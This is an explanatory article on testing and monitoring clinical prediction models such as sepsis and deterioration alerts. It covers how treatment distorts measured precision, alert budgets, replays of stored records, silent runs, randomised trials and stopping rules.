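Hospitals in the same network can differ almost as much as hospitals in two different countries. The nine US hospitals in the meta-analysis all ran the first Epic model. Its AUROC was lowest (0.54 and 0.56) in the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest (0.72) in the two where fewer than 5% did. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

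Since prevalence by itself doesn't change the AUROC, a more likely reason is that the hospitals with the most sepsis also have many very ill patients without it, whose data closely resemble those of patients with sepsis.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Everything described so far could happen even if nobody read the model's output. Once staff act on its alerts, the model also affects the outcomes used to judge it.

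Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis if nobody sees the alerts, and the model flags 60 of them along with 90 of the other 900. The first column shows the result of a silent test. In the second, staff treat every flagged patient, which prevents half of the 60 cases.

| | Nobody sees the alerts | Treatment prevents 30 cases | Treatment prevents 30 cases, and 30 false alerts become recorded sepsis |
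|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis recorded | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Flagged, no sepsis recorded | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Not flagged, sepsis recorded | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no sepsis recorded | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 43% | 60% |

Both columns describe the same model, but 30 fewer people get sepsis in the second. Each prevented case looks like a false alert in the records, so precision halves and recall falls by 17 points. If the treatment worked every time, precision and recall would both be zero, even though every case the model caught had been prevented.

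The third column adds the opposite effect, which Wong and colleagues warned about. Staff order cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients who don't have sepsis, and 30 of these patients then meet the definition. Every figure returns to its value in the silent test. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect by looking for a change in the rate of recorded sepsis. Here the rate is 10% before and after, even though staff have prevented 30 cases and recorded 30 in patients who didn't have sepsis. The two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they could well cancel in part, so a steady rate is less reassuring than it seems.

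The size of the distortion depends on which event the model predicts and how well treatment prevents it. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which predicts septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. The paper cites research showing that the system reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics. Prompt antibiotics probably stop sepsis from turning into shock more often than they stop sepsis itself, so the distortion is probably larger for a model that predicts shock or death than for one that predicts sepsis.

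Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. A model trained on the second column would put the risk of previously flagged patients at 20% instead of 40%. If staff act on risks of 30% or more, the alerts and extra treatment would stop, and the 30 cases would come back.

### Monitoring a model that staff act on

Judging the model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but the overall error rate among these patients can change even when the model hasn't. Staff mostly treat high-risk patients, so untreated patients are mostly low-risk, and the mix shifts as staff trust the model more or less. Feng and colleagues proved that this method still works for the event rate at each level of predicted risk, provided that one of two conditions holds.

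One condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would fall ill without treatment. Suppose staff treat 120 of the 150 flagged patients in the example, chosen at random. About 12 of the 30 untreated patients will develop sepsis, which gives the correct risk of 40%. If staff instead leave untreated the patients who look well, perhaps only six of the 30 will develop sepsis, and the model will seem to overestimate the risk.

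The other condition allows for this bias if it stays constant over time. A steady 20% among the untreated would then mean that nothing had changed, and a rise to 30% would mean that something had, although neither figure is the true risk.

Feng and colleagues' method keeps a running total that grows when outcomes depart from the earlier pattern, and it raises an alarm when the total is larger than chance would explain. In simulations, the alarm generally came later when staff trusted the model more, because the model had got worse mainly for high-risk patients and staff left few of those patients untreated. The hospitals that rely most on a model may therefore be the slowest to find out that it has got worse.

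They also applied the method to records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, after the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed its mix of patients. The alarm is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' assumption that treatment depended only on the predicted risk, which can't be proved from these records.

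*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy et al., 2024) compares six ways of monitoring a simulated model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. In three of them, the hospital decides partly at random who gets a follow-up appointment, which removes the bias. Randomisation made it faster to detect when the model got worse for patients who received an appointment, but slower to detect when it got worse for those who didn't. The most sensitive approach checked whether the predicted risks were more extreme than the observed rates in any group of patients, and it worked about as well without randomisation.

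That helps because randomising a follow-up appointment is much easier to defend than randomising antibiotics for a patient who may have sepsis. A seventh method, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest when the model got worse for everybody but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fastest in the first case partly because its measured precision had already dropped at launch.

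A hospital can also evaluate a model by whether patients do better, instead of whether each alert was right. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) does this for Epic's sepsis model. It compares deaths, long stays and antibiotic use before August 2024, when clinicians couldn't see the model's scores, with the four months after they could. Models trained on the earlier period estimate what would have happened without the alerts. This design doesn't count a prevented case as a false alert, but any other change at the hospital during those four months could look like an effect of the alerts.

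A staff shortage can also provide a comparison group. If a team has time for only 100 of the 150 flagged patients and sees them in order of arrival, the other 50 go untreated for reasons that may have little to do with their health. At the 40% precision measured in the silent test, about 20 of those 50 will develop sepsis. If the team sees the sickest patients first, the 50 left over will be healthier than the 100 who were seen, and the comparison will be biased. The hospital can use this comparison only if it records which alerts nobody answered and why.

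## Checking the assumptions before launch

A hospital can find most of these problems before any alert reaches a nurse. The first checks need only arithmetic and old records, so it makes sense to finish them before paying to run the classifier live.

Suppose a classifier scores each of a hospital's 200 patients once an hour for the risk of collapse, making 4,800 predictions a day. In testing, it had a false-positive rate of 1% per prediction and warned of 60% of collapses. About two patients collapse each day.

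### Writing down the workflow

The hospital should first write down who will get an alert, when, and what that person will do next. This tests the assumption that somebody can act on a correct prediction. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that hospitals had put into use, including several for which this assumption failed. A system based on the NEWS points score sent 175,357 alerts at two Duke University hospitals, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the study found no effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Another model at Duke predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, but staff could act on only about a quarter of the flagged discharges.

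In the 200-patient hospital, the bedside nurse might get the alert on her phone, spend ten minutes checking the patient, and call a doctor if something is wrong. The system never tells her that a patient is safe, so when it misses an event, the patient loses only the chance of earlier help. She needs one warning per event, before she has noticed the problem herself. From these details, the hospital can tell which numbers in the test report matter.

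### Converting rates into alerts per day

The next check is whether staff have time for the alerts. Nearly all of the 4,800 daily predictions are negative cases, so a false-positive rate of 1% gives about 48 false positives a day. The classifier catches 60% of the two daily events, an average of 1.2 a day, so there are about 40 false positives for each caught event. At ten minutes each, the false positives take about eight staff hours a day.

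If staff already suspected half of the caught events, the classifier catches only 0.6 events a day that they had not suspected. That makes 80 false positives, or more than 13 hours of checking, for each of those events.

Calculating the load on one person also helps. A nurse with five patients would get 0.6 false alerts per 12-hour shift, or nine a month if she works 15 shifts. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sent about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, according to Amusa and colleagues, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after its launch, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

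Both rates must use the right unit of scoring. If 40 new patients arrive each day and stay for five days on average, a false-positive rate of 1% *per stay* means one wrongly flagged patient every two or three days. A rate of 1% per hourly score would produce 120 times as many false alarms, because each patient is scored 120 times on average.

The same conversion works outside hospitals. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests software that looks for tampering in industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, as many as the 30-bed ward scored every 15 minutes, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day. The paper sets the permitted false-positive rate from this schedule before seeing any results, then compares detectors by their recall at that rate. It also notes that a detector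 that decides less often raises fewer false alarms at the same false-positive rate. Scoring the 200 patients every four hours would cut the 48 false positives to 12, but some warnings would come later and others would be missed.

### Replaying stored records in time order

A replay runs the classifier through old records hour by hour, using only what each record contained at that hour. It scores every patient on the real schedule and applies the real threshold and pause between alerts. This tests the assumption that the cases in the test set resemble the stream of cases in use.

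Suppose the replay shows that the 48 false positives a day come from only 12 patients, each of whom the classifier flags for four hours in a row. With a four-hour pause on repeat alerts, the nurses get 12 false alerts a day instead of 48 and spend two hours checking them instead of eight. If the classifier still warns of 60% of events, that is ten false alerts per caught event. Nobody could have worked this out from the false-positive rate, because it doesn't show how the errors cluster.

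*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the P-WIN model on past admissions at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN predicts emergencies in intensive care, such as a cardiac arrest or the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube, up to 12 hours ahead. The researchers trained it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and tested it on 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022.

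They first tested the model in the usual way, taking a single random moment from each admission without an emergency. About 7% of the cases were positive. The AUROC was 0.95 for predicting emergencies two hours ahead and 0.93 for 12 hours ahead. At a recall of 80%, the model flagged only 1.6 to 2.4 cases for each correct flag.

They then replayed the same two years with a prediction every hour and a 12-hour pause after each alert. To warn of 80% of emergencies, the model had to send 0.20 alerts per patient per day, or about ten in each 12-hour shift on a 100-bed unit. It now flagged 9.3 admissions for each one in which it gave a correct warning. The model was the same, but during a child's week-long stay it had 168 chances to raise a false alert, compared with one in the first test.

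The replay also compared P-WIN with the unit's existing tool, a set of fixed rules that warned of 38% of emergencies. With its threshold set to catch the same share, P-WIN sent 0.03 alerts per patient per day, compared with 0.10 for the rules.

A replay sometimes rules a model out. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* tested several models in simulated continuous monitoring. At a threshold of 0.5, one model alerted for 7.1% to 7.6% of patients who never had a kidney injury, and another alerted for more than 98%.

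### Testing an alert budget on later data

An alert budget is a limit on false alerts, such as 12 a day. Developers choose a threshold that keeps false alerts within the limit on one set of records, then apply it unchanged to another. This tests whether a threshold chosen today will still produce a tolerable number of alerts next year.

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tried this on 350 US stocks. The event to forecast was the start of a spell in which a price accelerates too fast for ordinary fluctuation, according to a statistical test of a kind that central banks use to watch for bubbles. Singh set thresholds for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per stock per year and applied them to later periods. Three models and three forecast lengths gave nine results for each budget.

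| Planned false alerts per stock per year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate on later data | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Highest rate on later data | 1.20 | 1.57 | 2.48 |

The strictest budget was the least reliable, with one model sending 2.4 times as many false alerts as planned. This is unsurprising because a strict budget puts the threshold among the few highest scores, where a small shift in the scores changes the number of alerts a lot. If false alerts at the 200-patient hospital exceeded the plan by the same factor, they would rise from 12 to 29 a day, and checking them would take nearly five hours instead of two.

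A system can stay within its limit on false alerts and still not be useful. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, tested warnings of low blood pressure during surgery. The limit was 0.25 false alerts an hour, and one version produced 0.23 an hour on new patients. But it warned of only 96 of 589 episodes (16.3%), a median of six minutes ahead, and its precision was 14%.

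There were also more alerts in total than a reader would expect from the budget, about 0.45 an hour. Roughly a third of them came while pressure was already low or repeated an earlier warning, and Zhao's definition of a false alert excluded these. An anaesthetist would still hear them, so a budget should cover every alert that interrupts somebody. Zhao's test patients were not from a later period either, so the result shows that the threshold carried over to other patients, but not whether it would carry over to another year.

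*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested warnings of low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, aiming for two false alarms per patient per day. In one group of patients, all nine forecasting methods exceeded that target, with between 2.5 and 2.8. In another group, all nine came within 0.1 of it. The researchers had set the thresholds for the first group on about 11 patients, who may have had unusually few false alarms.

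Even when the alarm rate is right, an average can hide poor performance in some situations. At the same target, the methods warned of 49.5% of low-blood-sugar episodes that began soon after an insulin dose, compared with 67.6% of the others. Patients may need the warning most after a dose, because taking another while the first is still active can cause a dangerous low.

### What a small test can rule out

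Suppose the hospital runs the classifier on 3,000 negative cases and gets no false positives. If the true false-positive rate were f, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)^3000. That chance falls below 5% once f is above 0.1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of cases.)

At 4,800 predictions a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% still means nearly five false positives a day. To show that the classifier makes no more than one a day, the hospital would need to test it on 14,400 negatives without an error.

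Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but repeated predictions about one patient are not. The 200 patients generate 3,000 predictions in 15 hours. If the classifier tends to flag a patient either all day or never, the hospital has in effect tested only 200 cases, and dividing three by 200 gives a limit of 1.5% of patients. At that limit, three patients on the wards could be wrongly flagged at any time, and at 24 predictions each, they could produce 72 false positives a day.

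When there are some false positives, the usual remedy is to resample patients. A program draws 200 patients at random from the 200 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the predictions about each patient it draws and recalculates the number of false alerts per day. After a couple of thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range that allows for clustering. Zhao used 2,000 rounds, as did Namazi and Shakeri. The method fails when the test had no false positives, because every round then gives zero, so the hospital has to use three divided by the number of patients instead.

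Recall is uncertain too, because events are rare. In a month, the 200-patient hospital would have about 60 events. If the classifier caught 36 of them, the 95% interval for recall would run from 47% to 71%, so there could be anywhere from 34 to 51 false positives per caught event. It would take about 370 events, or six months of records, to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side.

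Adding more patients from the same month doesn't show how much months differ. Singh had hundreds of thousands of daily records but only five test periods, and treated the period as the unit of analysis. With five periods, if two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other in every period one time in 16.

### Varying prevalence and the worth of an alert

So far the calculation has used one guess for the number of events and one for how many of them staff already suspect. Both could be wrong, so the hospital should check whether other values would change its decision. This table gives the number of false positives per new catch, without a pause.

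| Events per day | Staff suspected none of the caught events | Staff suspected half | Staff suspected three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose the nurses would make up to 50 needless checks to find one patient whom nobody had suspected, which in net-benefit terms means acting on a risk of about 2%. Only three of the nine cells are within that limit. If the four-hour pause from the replay hides no first warnings, it divides every number by four, and eight of the nine cells are then within the limit. The pause therefore matters more to this decision than fairly large errors in either guess.

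Sudden changes can also exceed the range that seemed reasonable. In one study reviewed by Amusa and colleagues, sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the hospital temporarily switched the model off. The same rise would increase the 200-patient hospital's false positives from 48 to 69 a day, which would take more than 11 hours to check.

Old records make it easier to count events than to find the share that staff already suspected. The time of the first relevant order gives a rough estimate of that share. For a better estimate, the team can show nurses a few dozen replayed alerts, with only the information available at the time, and ask whether each would have changed what they did.

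### Running the classifier silently

In a silent run, the classifier scores live patients while nobody sees the output. This tests whether the inputs arrive in time and in the same form as in the stored records, and whether today's patients resemble those in the records.

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the children's intensive-care model silently for 90 days from January to April 2026. They kept the threshold from the replay and the 12-hour pause, but scored each patient every 30 minutes. The trial included 1,005 patients and 99 emergencies.

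| | Replay, 2021–22 | Silent run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Admissions with alerts, per correct one | 9.3 | 8.3 |

The replay predicted the alert burden almost exactly. The fall in recall could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the silent run is 64% to 81%. The silent run also used a stricter rule, counting a warning only if it came at least an hour before the emergency.

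However, only 4% of the individual alerts in the silent run were correct, or about one in 25. The figure of 8.3 is lower because it counts each admission once, however many false alerts the child had. An emergency could have two correct alerts 12 hours apart, so there were between about 25 and 50 alerts per caught emergency. The estimate from the first test, which used one random moment per admission, was about two.

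Tweedy and colleagues accept that 4% may be too low for alerts that interrupt people. They suggest showing moderate risks on a screen or discussing them at team meetings, and interrupting staff only for the highest risks. They also argue that the number of alerts over time matters more than precision. That argument is reasonable for one nurse, since 0.21 alerts per patient per day means an alert every few days for each patient. It's less convincing for a doctor who covers the whole unit and would get about 20 alerts a day.

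Unlike the replay, the silent run exposed technical faults and allowed a comparison with the staff's own judgment at the time. Requests to the hospital's record system sometimes failed, and a round of predictions took a median of eight minutes, so scores were already slightly out of date when they appeared. The clinical teams met twice a day to name the patients they thought most at risk, and this caught 23% of the emergencies. Even if P-WIN caught all of those too, about 49 of its 72 catches were patients the meetings hadn't named. Some nurses may have been worried without saying so at a meeting, so the true number of new catches is probably lower.

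Most of the emergencies the model missed came early in a child's stay, a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. The researchers had left out of the training data any admission whose only emergency came in the first 16 hours. A hospital that wants help with new arrivals would need a different model.

Other silent runs have found larger falls. *From prediction to practice*, a hospital study of missed MRI appointments that shares its main title with the blood-sugar paper, ran its model silently for 13 months on 5,882 appointments. The AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. The study attributes part of the fall to changes in the data. The model's most important input was the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with no recorded reason had fallen from about 14% to 5–6% by the end of the project. *An agentic AI system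 enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which searched clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment, also reports weaker results in a three-month silent run than on old notes.

The 200-patient hospital would need about six months to measure recall to within five percentage points, but a few weeks would be enough to find out whether inputs are missing or the classifier is producing twice as many alerts as planned.

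### Checking live data before the outcomes are known

During a silent run, the inputs arrive immediately but the outcomes arrive later, sometimes much later. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a way to check accuracy without waiting for outcomes. They train a second, simpler model on labelled data that the classifier hasn't seen. This model estimates the probability that each of the classifier's answers is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. It then makes the same estimate for every case in the labelled test set and in the new, unlabelled data. If the classifier is as accurate as before, the average estimates for the two sets should be close.

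The user chooses the largest acceptable fall in accuracy, say three percentage points. The statistical test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than that, and the filter returns "suitable" only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". A sample therefore can't pass just because it is too small to show a problem. On satellite images of land use, the filter detected every fall of more than three points.

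The method depends on the second model's estimates remaining accurate on the new data. Pouget and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. The method works best when the mix of cases has changed but the link between inputs and outcomes hasn't.

Singh's stock data include a failure of the other kind. In the second half of 2010, one model's AUROC for onsets within ten days was 0.137, so it ranked the stocks almost backwards. Yet the inputs had moved less from their usual values than in another period when nothing went wrong. The relation between volatility and the event had changed, which no check on the inputs alone can detect.

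Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare event, as it was for the sepsis model. The 200-patient hospital's classifier would become more accurate if it stopped flagging anyone. The filter could give this hospital early notice that patients or records have changed, but it couldn't confirm that the classifier still catches events.

### Testing with staff

A silent run can't show how people will respond to the alerts. Nurses may ignore them, trust them too much, or take the absence of an alert as reassurance. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that once a prediction triggers an action, the model has become part of a treatment, and the question is whether the whole workflow improves outcomes. Even close agreement between staff and the model is weak evidence of sensible use, because it could also come from excessive trust.

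*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends following the silent run with a small pilot, and then comparing patients treated with the model to patients treated without it over the same period. The pilot covers practical matters, such as whether alerts reach the right person and why staff override them.

The strongest comparison assigns wards at random. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues did this with 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024). CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from how nurses document their care, since worried nurses check patients more often and write more. In half of the units, the patient list showed each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon, which was updated every hour and didn't interrupt anybody.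 Staff in the other units saw no icon.

Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter with the icon, but unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more common.

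The extra transfers may be how the system helped, if staff moved patients sooner. But the analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Because the units with the icon had more transfers, this rule may have removed more deaths from their total. The fall in deaths is large enough that the rule probably doesn't explain all of it, but 35.6% may be too high.

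The model's measured precision would be a poor guide here, for the same reason as with sepsis alerts that prompt antibiotics. Transfer to intensive care was one of the outcomes the researchers had trained the model to predict.

Other trials have found smaller benefits or none. In one that Amusa and colleagues include, wards started using a digital early warning score at different times, and the score changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in Thailand, in which the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, even though the model's AUROC was 0.93. Staff there were already fast, so the alerts could save little time.

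The 200-patient hospital couldn't measure an effect on deaths by itself. Suppose 15% of patients who collapse die, and a new warning halves that risk. The classifier catches 60% of events, but staff already suspect half of those, so it gives a new warning for 30% of events and deaths would fall from 15% to 12.75%. A trial would need about 3,700 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take ten years at two events a day. The hospital should join a larger trial if it can. Otherwise it can compare wards on things that change faster, such as how soon staff respond to a collapse and how much time they spend on alerts, though these don't prove that patients lived longer.

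### When to stop

The hospital should set its limits before each step, while it still has no results to defend. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside limits fixed in advance. For the checks before launch, these are the signs that should stop it:

| Check | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Nobody can name the person who will act on an alert, or the action |
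| Alerts per day | Checking the alerts takes more time than staff have |
| Replay | The classifier flags most patients who never have the event, or the pause hides first warnings |
| Alert budget | Later records produce far more alerts than planned, or the test is too small to rule that out |
| Varied assumptions | A realistic change in the number of events makes the alerts not worth checking |
| Silent run | Inputs often arrive late or not at all, or most correct alerts come after staff have acted |
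| Test with staff | Staff ignore most alerts, or check patients less often when no alert has come |
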